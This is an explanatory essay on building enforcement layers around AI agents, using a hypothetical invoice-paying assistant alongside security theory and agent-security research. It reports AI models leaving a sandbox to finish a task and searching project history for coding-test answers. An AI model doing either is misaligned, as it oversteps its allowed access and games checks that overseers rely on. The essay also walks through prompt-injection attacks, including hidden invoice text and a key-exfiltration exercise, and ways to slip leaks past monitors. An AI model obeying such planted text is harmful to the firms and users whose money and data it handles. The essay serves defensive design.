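# Correct-by-construction design for software driven by untrusted AI

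## What it means for safety to hold whatever the AI does

Correct-by-construction design is a way of building software so that a stated property follows from the design, and nobody has to establish it afterwards by testing. Computer scientists developed the idea for ordinary programs from the late 1960s onwards. Engineers now apply it to systems that contain an AI model by surrounding the model with conventional software that enforces certain rules whatever the model outputs.

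An AI model alone produces only text. It becomes part of an *agent* when a program carries out the actions it chooses. The model outputs a request to use a *tool*, such as a function that sends an email. The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. Brooker argues in *Agent Safety is a Box* that the place to control an agent is between the request and the tool, because the model's computation changes nothing outside the program until a tool runs. The software placed there, the *enforcement layer*, permits, changes or refuses each action according to a set of rules called the *policy*. Brooker works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services and uses his employer's product as the example, but his argument doesn't depend on that product.

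### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a small firm runs an AI assistant that reads a mailbox and a shared folder, sends mail and pays invoices. The owner requires that payments go only to registered suppliers and total no more than 5,000 euros a day.

An invoice arrives with text that a human reader does not see but the model receives, because it works from the text of the file. According to the hidden text, the supplier's bank account has changed, and the assistant should pay the new account and forward a contract from the shared folder to an outside address.

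This is *prompt injection*, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. It is harder to deal with because agents sometimes have good reason to follow instructions in what they read. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note that an agent learns to use a tool from its documentation, and that an agent asked to summarise one bug report may legitimately follow a link to a second. In their account, whether a change of course is useful or harmful depends on where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Invoices are difficult even by that standard, because an invoice is a stranger's request for money, and an assistant that ignored all such requests could never pay one.

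### For every behaviour

The approach differs from other kinds of AI safety work in its quantifier. The guarantee has this form:

Every run of the whole system satisfies the rule, whatever the model does and whatever the outside world may send in.

"Behaviour" means any way of turning what the model has read into a next output. It covers the model as its makers trained it, the same model under the influence of hidden text, and a different model that somebody installs next year. If an attacker could replace the model and type the tool requests by hand, and the day's payments still could not exceed 5,000 euros, then the firm has a guarantee that holds whatever the model does.

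Brooker gives an example similar to the invoice rules. Suppose the layer allows a refund only up to the original purchase price, and only once per order. Then anyone can calculate the most that could be paid out in refunds without knowing about the latest prompt injection.

Safety holds whatever the model and the outside world do, provided the enforcement layer is correct. This does not guarantee that the assistant is useful, since one with every tool disconnected would still satisfy both of the owner's payment rules. Brooker therefore treats careful prompting and steering of the model as good ways to get the job done, but insufficient for safety.

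### Deriving the check from the rule

*Correct by construction* (2018) traces the idea to the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's papers of 1969 and 1971, but its core already appears in his *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968). Dijkstra began with a specification (a precise statement of what the program must or must not do) and asked what program would meet it, while other researchers at the time tried to prove that a finished program met its specification.

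In his example, two processes share a buffer. One adds items and the other removes them, and the second must never remove an item from an empty buffer. If n is the number of items, the requirement is n ≥ 0. Adding an item is safe because n ≥ 0 implies n + 1 ≥ 0. Removing one is safe only if n ≥ 1 beforehand, so the program has to check that condition only before a removal.

The same method works for the owner's daily limit. Let s be the total paid today; the rule is s ≤ 5,000. Resetting s to zero at midnight cannot break the rule. A payment of a euros changes s to s + a, so the layer must allow a payment only if s + a ≤ 5,000. Working this out also reveals two problems. A request to pay minus 4,000 euros would pass the check and lower s, which would allow 4,000 euros too much in payments later that day, so the layer must also require a > 0. And if two requests for 3,000 euros arrive together,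 the layer might check both while s is still zero and let both through. Dijkstra had the same problem with the buffer and solved it by making the check and the update a single step that the other process cannot interrupt.

This derivation doesn't depend on the reason for a payment, so it holds whether the requests come from a loyal assistant or a hijacked one.

*Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) describes programs in which each command has a condition, or guard, in front of it. When several guards are true at once, the machine may pick any of their commands, and the programmer doesn't control which. To guarantee a result R, at least one guard must be true, and *every* command whose guard is true must lead to R. Dijkstra was writing about ordinary programs, but an AI model fits the role of the arbitrary chooser rather well. The designer makes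 sure that each available option is acceptable instead of trying to predict which one the model will choose.

The case against relying on tests is just as old. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) said that testing can show that bugs are present but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He proposed developing the proof and the program together, since attempting a proof afterwards only adds to the programmer's burden.

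### The reference monitor

The protective side of the subject began separately, in the military. The United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some would be able to write and run their own programs, and any of them might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is an expert panel's report on what could be done.

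The Air Force's problem resembles the one posed by an AI agent. In both cases, the threat is already inside the system, has legitimate access, and can run arbitrary programs. An agent makes up its program as it goes along, so there is no fixed code to inspect in advance.

Anderson's answer was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach a file, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. He set three requirements for it:

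1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It always runs; no access goes around it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

He then checked a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell machine, against the list. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system did much of its work on a user's behalf with that check switched off, which broke the second requirement. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would break the third, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

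Anderson also made Dijkstra's point about testing in the context of security. Teams of hired attackers were already probing military systems, and so far they had always got in. He wrote that if a team failed, the only conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown. Likewise, an AI agent's security is still unknown after it withstands a round of attacks.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from experience. *Complete mediation* requires a check on every access. *Economy of mechanism* calls for a small and simple design, because people don't try forbidden routes in normal work, and a hole there goes unnoticed until someone inspects the code line by line. *Fail-safe defaults* means listing what is allowed and refusing everything else. If the owner's list of approved payees omits a supplier, that supplier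 goes unpaid and complains, so the owner learns of the error. If the owner instead blocked only known fraudsters, a missing name would let money go out unnoticed. *Least privilege* gives each component only the permissions its task needs, so the assistant can read the supplier register but not change it.

The other four come up less often in work on agents, but they also fit the invoice case. *Separation of privilege* is the two-key rule, so adding a new supplier might need the consent of both the owner and the bookkeeper. *Open design* means that the protection works even against an attacker who has read its code. *Least common mechanism* means that users share as little machinery as possible, because anything shared can carry information from one to another. *Psychological acceptability* means that controls are easy enough for people to apply correctly.

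Saltzer and Schroeder offered these as warnings, since nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. They also pointed out that "prevent all unauthorised use" is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it would require showing that its designers had thought of every threat. They cautioned that designers who concentrate on a mechanism that is logically impossible to defeat may come to trust the whole system more than they should.

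### What must work for the guarantee to hold

For an agent, complete mediation means that every effect on the outside world passes through the enforcement layer. This is easy to get wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder insisted that the checks cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. *How we contain Claude across products* describes a gap in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it works there, but it used to read the folder's settings before asking, and those settings could contain commands. An attacker who had planted a settings file in a shared project could therefore run code on a developer's machine before the developer had agreed to anything. Anthropic has since changed the program to read the settings after asking.

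The layer also has to sit at a level where the meaning of an action is clear. If the invoice assistant pays by calling a payment function, the layer receives an account number and an amount. If it pays by operating the bank's website, the layer receives mouse clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu and colleagues think writing rules at that level is pointless. They describe a system for browser agents that applies its rules to the messages between browser and website, where the meaning of an action is clear again.

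The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In the invoice case, it consists of the layer's code, the operating system under it, the connection to the bank, the supplier register and anyone who may edit it, and the clock that decides when a new day begins. Anderson's 1972 concept similarly assumed reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware.

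The model is not on the list, and the design depends on keeping it off. Suppose the owner adds a second AI model that judges whether an unusual payment looks honest and can approve it. That model is now part of the trusted base, and the guarantee becomes statistical. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a monitor decides correctly 99% of the time, attackers can search for the other 1%, and they have efficient ways to do so. Nor can anyone prove that a language model will always apply a policy correctly. The researchers call provable defences on such a base a "challenging—perhaps impossible—task".

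### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks of agents into three kinds. A user may direct the agent to do harm, out of malice or carelessness. For example, a bookkeeper at the invoice firm might tell the assistant to pay a friend. The model may also do something harmful that no one asked for, such as paying the same bill twice because no confirmation came back. Finally, an outsider may attack through prompt injection, as with the invoice with the hidden text, or by conventional means.

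The second kind can persist as models improve. Anthropic writes that better models make fewer blunders but are also better at finding methods that nobody thought to forbid. The company has seen its own models leave a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach) to finish a task, and look through a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

A boundary on actions covers all three kinds because it does not depend on the cause. A password that never enters the agent's environment cannot leak from it, whoever wants it. This is useful because real incidents do not always fit just one kind. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher sent a colleague an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. Along with routine steps, the prompt included an instruction to read a file of access keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside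 address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. Defences inside the model look for departures from what the user wants, but the user had entered these instructions himself. According to Anthropic, only the environment could have stopped this, by blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the file out of reach.

If the bookkeeper is allowed to add suppliers, no boundary around the assistant will stop him from registering his friend as one and then having the assistant pay the friend.

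### What a small failure rate adds up to

Most defences in use against prompt injection make attacks succeed less often. Developers train models to resist planted instructions, and they add classifiers, which are smaller models that flag suspicious text or actions. Asking a person for approval also reduces successful attacks but can't rule them out, since people miss things too.

Some of these defences are good. On a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks by the security company Gray Swan, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against the model Claude Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's figures of May 2026. When the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt each one to the earlier results, the success rate was 5 to 6%. A separate classifier in Claude Code catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, meaning steps beyond what the user asked for, before they take effect.

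The firm, however, does not face one attacker once. Call 100 adaptive attempts a campaign, take the success rate as 5%, and suppose that 20 campaigns come the firm's way. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. At 6% per campaign it would be 71%.

That calculation assumes the campaigns are independent, meaning that whether one succeeds has no bearing on the others. Real campaigns probably aren't. If all 20 attackers use the same trick, and it either works on the model or doesn't, they succeed or fail together. The chance of any success is then back at 5%, but a success means all 20 get through. The expected number of successful campaigns is one either way, because averages add up whether or not the events are independent. Attackers who learn from each other's successes would also raise the success rate over time. The benchmark's scenarios differ from the email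 this firm receives, so the 64% is best read as an indication of how quickly small rates accumulate.

If the trusted base works and the daily limit is in the enforcement layer, the campaigns together cannot move more than 5,000 euros in a day, however many there are.

That proviso is itself uncertain, because enforcement layers have bugs. Anthropic found that the well-tested isolation software in its products had been dependable, while a network filter it had built itself had failed. I would still not call the two kinds of uncertainty equivalent.

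A flaw in the layer is in fixed code, so whoever finds it can repair it, and the repair works against every later attempt of the same kind. Retraining a model, by contrast, leaves it with a different failure rate. If the layer is small enough, a proof can also rule out whole classes of flaw.

Anthropic uses both kinds of defence, and for good reason: defences in the model also reduce harms that no rule in the layer describes.

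### The rules the owner wants

Two rules about money are not all that the owner cares about. A fuller list might look like this.

| Rule | What the layer would have to examine | Concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments go only to registered suppliers | The account number and the register | Action |
| Payments stay within 5,000 euros a day | The amount and the running total | Action |
| The assistant never changes the register | Which tool the model requests | Action |
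| Contracts do not leave the firm | The recipient and the attachments, but also the wording of the mail | Partly action, partly meaning |
| The firm pays only what it owes | Whether the goods came and the price is right | Meaning |
| Mails to suppliers are true and promise nothing the owner has not agreed to | What the sentences mean | Meaning |

The first three rules block the attempt to change the payee, because the new account is not in the register and the assistant cannot add it. The owner could easily forget the third rule, and without it the first gives no protection.

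The contract is harder to protect. The layer can refuse to attach a file from the contracts folder to an external email, but this doesn't stop the model from writing the terms in the body in its own words. The owner could limit outgoing mail to known addresses, but then the assistant could not answer a new customer.

The layer has nothing definite to check for the last two rules. Brooker distinguishes what agents do from what they say, and mostly limits his argument to what they do. But even a payment can be permissible as an action and wrong because of what it pays for. If a registered supplier bills 4,000 euros for goods that never arrived, paying the bill breaks none of the three rules that concern only actions.

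The owner can sometimes replace a rule about meaning with a rule about actions that approximates it. For example, the layer could require each payment to match the supplier and amount of an open purchase order, and close the order once it is paid. That would prevent double payments and payments for goods that nobody ordered. It would not prevent payment to a supplier who has a genuine order but delivers nothing or sends the wrong parts.

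## Which rules a boundary can enforce

Some rules concern only actions, but the enforcement layer still cannot uphold them. Suppose the owner adds a rule that every supplier who sends an invoice must eventually get a reply. The layer can recognise invoices and replies without interpreting their contents. But it can only permit, change or refuse actions that the assistant requests, so it cannot enforce this rule if the assistant never requests a reply.

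### Safety and liveness

Theorists treat a run of a system as a sequence of actions, possibly endless, and many rules as tests that each run either passes or fails. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs after finitely many actions, and no later action can undo it. For example, once a payment takes Tuesday's total to 5,200 euros, the run has broken the daily limit, whatever the assistant does later. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as every supplier getting a reply. A supplier who has waited three years may still get one tomorrow, so no finite record proves a violation.

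More exactly, for a rule P:

- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite run has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

"Safety" in this sense needn't have anything to do with danger. "No mail on Sundays" is a safety property too.

Many rules combine safety and liveness. "Every invoice gets exactly one reply" has a safety part (at most one reply) and a liveness part (at least one reply eventually). The layer can enforce the safety part by refusing a second reply.

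### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Some mechanisms enforce rules only by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before a step that would break a rule. Anderson's reference monitor works this way, and so do firewalls. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties.

The monitor follows only the run in progress, so the rule has to be a test that applies to one run at a time. The monitor also has no information about the future. If the actions so far violate the rule, it must already have stepped in, even if a later action would have fixed the violation, because the program might end before taking that action. And whenever the monitor rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. Together these conditions define a safety property, which is a rule whose every violation shows within finitely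 many steps and can't be repaired by anything that happens later. A monitor that tried to enforce the reply rule would have to shut the assistant down when the first invoice arrived, because the supplier would not yet have a reply.

Schneider points out that a monitor that can report a refusal and let the program try something else enforces no more rules than one that must stop the program. The result therefore also covers a layer that refuses one tool request and lets the assistant continue.

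The layer also can't enforce some safety properties. If the owner changes the reply rule to require a reply within 30 days, it becomes a safety property, because the violation is complete on day 31. The layer still can't enforce it, because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider gives the example of a limit in seconds on how long a user may have to wait for a resource. If the limit counts program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it, since stopping the program also stops the count. The layer could therefore allow the assistant ten other actions after an invoice arrives and then refuse everything except a reply. A hijacked assistant might still never reply, but the layer would then block all its other actions.

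Refusing more actions than necessary never violates a safety property, so enforcing a strict rule also enforces every looser rule that follows from it. Several monitors on the same system together enforce all their rules, so the owner can write the rules separately and add them one at a time.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can suppress an action for a while or insert one of its own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call such monitors *edit automata* in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005).

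Suppose the owner wants an entry in the accounts to follow every payment. This is a liveness property, because a missing entry could always come later. When the assistant requests a payment, an edit automaton holds it back but reports it as accepted. When the assistant requests the matching entry, the automaton releases both. Without that entry, the bank never receives the payment. Databases use the same technique to make a group of changes take effect together or not at all.

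Ligatti and colleagues ask two things of an enforcement mechanism. It must be *sound*, meaning that every run the outside world observes obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that a run which already obeys the rule comes through unchanged. They show that edit automata can do both for what they call *renewal properties*. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when it passes through infinitely many moments at which everything so far obeys the rule, and at each of those moments the monitor can release what it holds. All safety properties qualify, and so do some liveness properties. (The monitor must also be able to check any finite run, and doing nothing must count as obeying.)

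A monitor that must preserve the order of requests can enforce the bookkeeping rule only if, from time to time, every payment requested so far has its entry. If the assistant always requests a new payment before it enters the previous one, this never happens, and the monitor releases nothing. A layer that may reorder requests can avoid this by releasing each payment together with its own entry.

The more serious limit is that some actions can't be delayed. As Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor can't hold back an email until it sees the reply. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies an assistant for email and payments whose gate must decide on each action immediately, before any irreversible effect. Such a gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access, but it can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed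 by a confirmation". If the gate lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it may disrupt a run in which the confirmation would have come. Letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't solve this problem.

The rules the owner can enforce therefore depend partly on which actions the firm can safely delay. A supplier won't usually notice that a payment left in the evening instead of the morning. For the reply rule, inserting an action is simpler than delaying one, because the layer can send every supplier a standard acknowledgement without waiting for the assistant.

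### One rule as an automaton

If a rule only bans attaching contracts to emails to outsiders, the assistant can still paraphrase them in the message. A stricter rule bars the assistant from emailing outsiders once it has read a confidential file.

Schneider writes such rules as *security automata*, and his first example forbids sending messages after reading a file. In each of its states, an automaton accepts certain actions, which may move it to another state. The version for the invoice firm needs only two states, "clean" and "exposed", and starts in "clean".

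| State | Requested action | Decision | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Read a confidential file | Allow | Exposed |
| Clean | Anything else, including mail to outsiders | Allow | Clean |
| Exposed | Mail to an outsider | Refuse | Exposed |
| Exposed | Anything else | Allow | Exposed |

On Monday the assistant reads an invoice, mails the supplier to confirm receipt, opens the supplier's contract to check the agreed price, and mails the bookkeeper. The automaton moves to "exposed" when the assistant opens the contract. It allows all four actions because the assistant mailed the supplier, the only outsider, before opening the contract.

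On Tuesday the assistant opens the contract and then, following instructions hidden in an invoice, asks to send the terms to an outside address. The automaton refuses because it is in the "exposed" state. It doesn't examine the wording, so paraphrasing the contract doesn't help the attacker.

On Wednesday the assistant opens the contract, finds that the price is correct and asks to write to the supplier, "Thank you, we will pay on Friday." The automaton blocks this as well. The mail is harmless, but the sequence of actions is the same as on Tuesday, when the assistant opened a confidential file and then asked to mail an outsider. The state also never returns to "clean", so opening one contract blocks all outside mail for the rest of the run. The owner can reduce this problem by starting a new run for each invoice, provided that nothing the assistant wrote while exposed carries over.

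Schneider warns that an automaton like this captures the informal rule only if its definition of sending includes every way to send, some of which may be deep inside the system. For example, if the table covers only mail, an assistant under an attacker's influence can leak the contract price by paying one euro to a complicit registered supplier and writing the price in the bank transfer's reference line.

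### Rules that compare several runs

The automaton is meant to keep secrets from influencing what outsiders receive, a requirement known as noninterference. It refuses too much because no test on single runs expresses that requirement exactly.

Suppose the price in a contract is either high or low, and the assistant ends a mail to a rival supplier with "let's talk on Tuesday" or "let's talk on Thursday". If all four possible runs occur equally often, the rival learns nothing about the price from the day. If a high price always goes with Tuesday and a low price with Thursday, only two runs remain, and the rival can infer the price from the day. But both of those runs were also in the harmless set of four, so a test that checks one run at a time must give them the same result in both sets.

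Schneider uses an argument of this kind to show that rules on information flow aren't safety properties and can't even be expressed as tests on single runs. A layer in the middle of one run receives the word "Tuesday" but can't determine which day would have appeared in the mail if the price had been low.

Monitors meant to prevent such leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule on single runs that implies the real requirement. The automaton does this for mail. Any mail that outsiders receive was sent before the assistant opened the file, so it can't depend on the file's contents. The two-state version handles Wednesday's mail incorrectly, but labels that follow each piece of data can bring the stricter rule closer to the real requirement.

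### Is containment uncomputable?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses the most gifted human minds. This seems to defeat the whole correct-by-construction approach. The paper defines a machine as containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting whenever its program would harm humans and allows it to act otherwise.

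The argument starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs it on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, making the prediction wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues take an arbitrary program T with an input I and build a second program that runs T on I in isolation and then harms people. The second program does harm exactly when T halts. A procedure that could tell for every program whether it does harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists and the question is *undecidable*. The researchers then assume that a superintelligence can run any program, which makes it undecidable whether a superintelligence will do harm.

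*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

The mathematics is sound, but its relevance to real systems is disputed. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones. A program that prints one line and stops is predictable, and people have proved far more complicated programs correct. The response adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. They think that an AI able to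 help with epidemics or climate change would need to use a general programming language and take the state of the world as input, and that verification methods for restricted programs would be useless for it.

The objection from Cambridge looks weaker on this point than it did in 2021, because coding agents now routinely run programs they have just written. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) define present agents as a fixed language model coupled to a general computing device, and derive undecidability from that coupling.

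But an enforcement layer doesn't need the restriction. For example, the program built by Alfonseca and colleagues could run behind the layer, with a payment to a thief's account as the harmful operation. The program runs T, then requests the payment. If T never stops, the layer receives no request. If T stops, the layer refuses the request because the account isn't in the supplier register. The rule holds in both cases, and nobody has to find out whether T stops. Looking up an account number in a finite list takes a limited time, whatever program sent the request.

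The same goes for "this agent stays within its refund limit", which *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) lists among the undecidable properties of arbitrary programs. It is undecidable from the agent's code, but the layer in Brooker's refund example only has to compare two amounts when a request comes in.

The theorem applies to a control strategy as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, which must stop everything harmful and allow everything else. It doesn't apply to the layer, because the layer blocks anything not on its list, even if it is harmless. As a result, the firm sometimes can't pay an honest supplier whom nobody has registered.

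### What undecidability still rules out

Nobody can build a perfect program inspector. Pérez-Acle considers an inspector that judges each program before it runs and must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For the rule "never perform the forbidden action", such evidence exists for every violation, because running the program long enough reveals it, but no system of evidence covers all the compliant programs. For confidentiality and for "always answers eventually", no system of evidence covers either all the compliant programs or all the violating ones.

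Longer rulebooks don't solve the problem, because any n-bit rulebook that never admits a bad program leaves out some good program of about n bits. A time limit on every program makes it decidable whether a program is good, but a checker that is always right must run for roughly the whole limit on some programs. A checkable list can still include everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse, with some programs in between that it may either admit or refuse.

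In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for an agent that reads mail from attackers, who can search for the hard cases.

The gatekeeper's problem comes back if the list of permitted actions includes "run this program". Suppose the assistant may save spreadsheets, and the bookkeeper's computer later runs a macro in one of them with the bookkeeper's permissions. The layer approved saving the file, but the macro's actions don't pass through the layer. The owner can route those actions through the layer or restrict what macros can do. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) notes that suitable restrictions on the programs a model may produce can make their behaviour decidable again. A simple example would be a macro language with no command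 for sending or paying.

Two further results suggest that the owner can't assume a system is safe because its parts are, or that it will stay safe after it changes. Franco and Gershenson find that agents which are safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, two assistants with separate daily limits of 5,000 euros can pay out 10,000 in a day, so a limit for the firm needs one shared total. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents a proof that, when a system rewrites itself, no algorithm can decide in general whether a property that holds now will survive the next rewrite. This is one more reason to keep the layer's code where the assistant can't change it, as Anderson required of the reference monitor.

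Finally, in the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, harm is a single, recognisable operation. In practice, it often results from a combination of permitted actions, and for open-ended tasks nobody can list the harmful combinations in advance. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), most existing systems verify the safety of individual actions, and none reliably extends this to whole tasks at scale.

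### Rules about content

"Never send a false statement" has the form of a safety property, because one false mail breaks it and no later correction changes that. But Schneider's automata require a test that a computer can carry out on each action, and the layer cannot test from the words alone whether "your delivery arrived damaged" is true. That depends on what is in the warehouse, and the same sentence may be true of one delivery and false of the next.

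For this reason, *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) limits its theorem about agent frameworks to *boundary-enforceable* rules, which depend only on the requested action, its effect at the boundary and the state of the system. The paper places truthfulness and non-deception outside this class.

A rule against manipulation is even harder for a boundary to enforce, because an assistant can mislead a supplier with true statements by leaving something out. Whether it did so depends on what the supplier already believed and what he would have decided with all the facts, so checking the rule again requires comparing the actual run with a hypothetical one.

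If the owner adds a judge, either a person or another model, the layer can enforce "send nothing that the judge rejects" without exception, but the judge and its mistakes become part of the trusted base. One rule in Ray's example bars the assistant from mailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Software can check the list exactly, but a judge has to decide whether a mail contains personal data, and the judge can be wrong. For a fixed stream of mails and fixed information about each one, Ray shows that there is a best possible trade-off between letting bad mails through and blocking good ones. No combination of judges using the same information can improve on it. Error rates measured on ordinary mail don't apply to mail that an attacker has reworded to get past the judge.

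The layer could also restrict the assistant to a set of fixed sentences and fill in the details from the firm's records, as in "We received invoice 1047 on 3 March." These sentences would be as reliable as the records. The assistant would still choose which sentence to send, so it could confirm receipt of an invoice without mentioning that the owner disputes it.

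## Limiting what the agent is permitted to do

An enforcement layer needs a list of what to permit. Many agents start with a very long list because they log in as the person they work for. If the owner of the invoice firm gives the assistant her own bank login, the assistant can do anything she can do at the bank, including close the account.

In security research, a program has *ambient authority* when it only has to name an object and an operation, and the system decides whether to allow the operation by looking at who is running the program. Most desktop software works this way, so a text editor can open any file that its user can open. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes the same all-or-nothing pattern in agents. A user who wants an agent to create one calendar event has to give it access to the whole calendar. An agent that is only supposed to find room for a meeting might then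 make room by deleting other events.

### The confused deputy

Ambient authority causes problems even when the program isn't malicious. Norm Hardy gave the standard example in 1988. A computing company had a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) with permission to write to the system directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. He didn't have permission to write to it, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler destroyed the billing records.

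Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy*. It wrote the statistics for itself and the debugging output for the user, but the operating system applied the compiler's rights to both writes.

An assistant with the owner's bank login is in the same position. A stranger can't take money out of the firm's account directly, but can send an invoice with hidden text that gives the assistant an account number to pay. If the assistant makes the payment, the bank allows it because it only checks that the login is permitted to make payments.

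### Capabilities

A *capability* is an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to use it. Anyone can type a file name, but the name carries no right to use the file. If Hardy's compiler had required a capability for the output file, the user could not have supplied the billing file, because he had no capability for it.

At the invoice firm, the layer could issue a token for each invoice from a registered supplier, such as "pay supplier 17, once, by Friday". No token exists for the attacker's account, so the assistant cannot pay into it even with the account number. This protection is weaker if the assistant holds many tokens at once. If it holds one for each of forty suppliers, the hidden text could still determine which of them gets paid.

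*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes capabilities designed for agents. Each capability records the resource, the permitted operations, any conditions, who issued it and who holds it. It can also have an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. The system separates what an agent can ask for from what it may do. An agent that writes its own tools can request more kinds of action, but a new tool brings no new rights over existing resources. Zhang's own tests of one configuration found no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals in 119 cases each.

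The holder of a capability can narrow it, for example from "pay any registered supplier" to "pay supplier 17 once", and pass the narrower version on. This is safe because the narrower version permits nothing that the original didn't.

Revoking a capability is harder, since copies of it may be in many places. The usual solution is to make every copy point to one record that the issuer can switch off. Agents complicate this because people can save and restore them. Suppose that on Tuesday the owner withdraws an assistant's right to make payments, and on Wednesday someone restores a copy saved on Monday. That copy still contains the right. In Zhang's system, the revocation overrides the restored state.

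Ordinary permissions can also be difficult to take back. In AC4A, removing an agent's permission to read the October calendar has no effect if the agent also has permission to read the whole year. Permissions last until the user removes them, so an agent given write access to change one appointment can later use it to delete another on the same day.

### From proposed call to execution

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose user asks it to work through a to-do list emailed by Alice. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address.

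Progent handles each step the agent takes as follows:

1. The model proposes a call, consisting of a tool name and arguments such as the recipient and text of an email.
2. The layer selects the rules for that tool.
3. It inserts the actual arguments into the rules' conditions. It tests the rules that forbid calls before the rules that allow them, and the first rule whose conditions hold decides.
4. If no rule matches, the layer refuses the call.
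5. The layer runs a permitted call unchanged. After a refusal, it stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error message so that the model can try something else.

In the example, the policy allows the agent to read emails and post to the user's own Slack account, but it has no rule that allows sending mail, so the layer refuses to forward the inbox. The model receives an error message and then posts the summary.

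A check like this does little good if someone can change the request afterwards. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) gives the example of an agent that emails an invoice to an approver. A trusted gateway writes the recipient, the invoice version and the other details in a fixed format and computes a keyed fingerprint of the result. The policy engine approves only that fingerprint. A separate program, the only one that can reach the email service, then recomputes the fingerprint from the request it receives. If the recipient has changed, the fingerprints differ and the program doesn't send the email. It also rejects approvals that are too old or have already been used, so an attacker can't repeat an action by reusing its approval.

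Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads during office, banking and travel tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.48% to 0.64%. Without attacks, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 70.10% to 60.82%. Both changes are partly due to another part of SecureClaw, which keeps sensitive text away from the model.

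### Four languages for rules

**Progent** attaches rules to tools. A rule's conditions can compare numbers, match text patterns and look up values in a list. A language model drafts the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Before any change takes effect, an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the layer applies the new policy P′ automatically only when

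A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs approval. Hidden text that alters the drafting model's output can therefore remove rights the task needs, but it can add rights only if the approver agrees.

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten other scenarios, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. In these tests, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. The reviewer had little to do because only 6% of the changes were expansions.

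*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on error-prone handwritten policies, and that hostile text in a tool's results could cause an update to loosen them. The solver detects every loosening, but someone still has to reject the bad ones.

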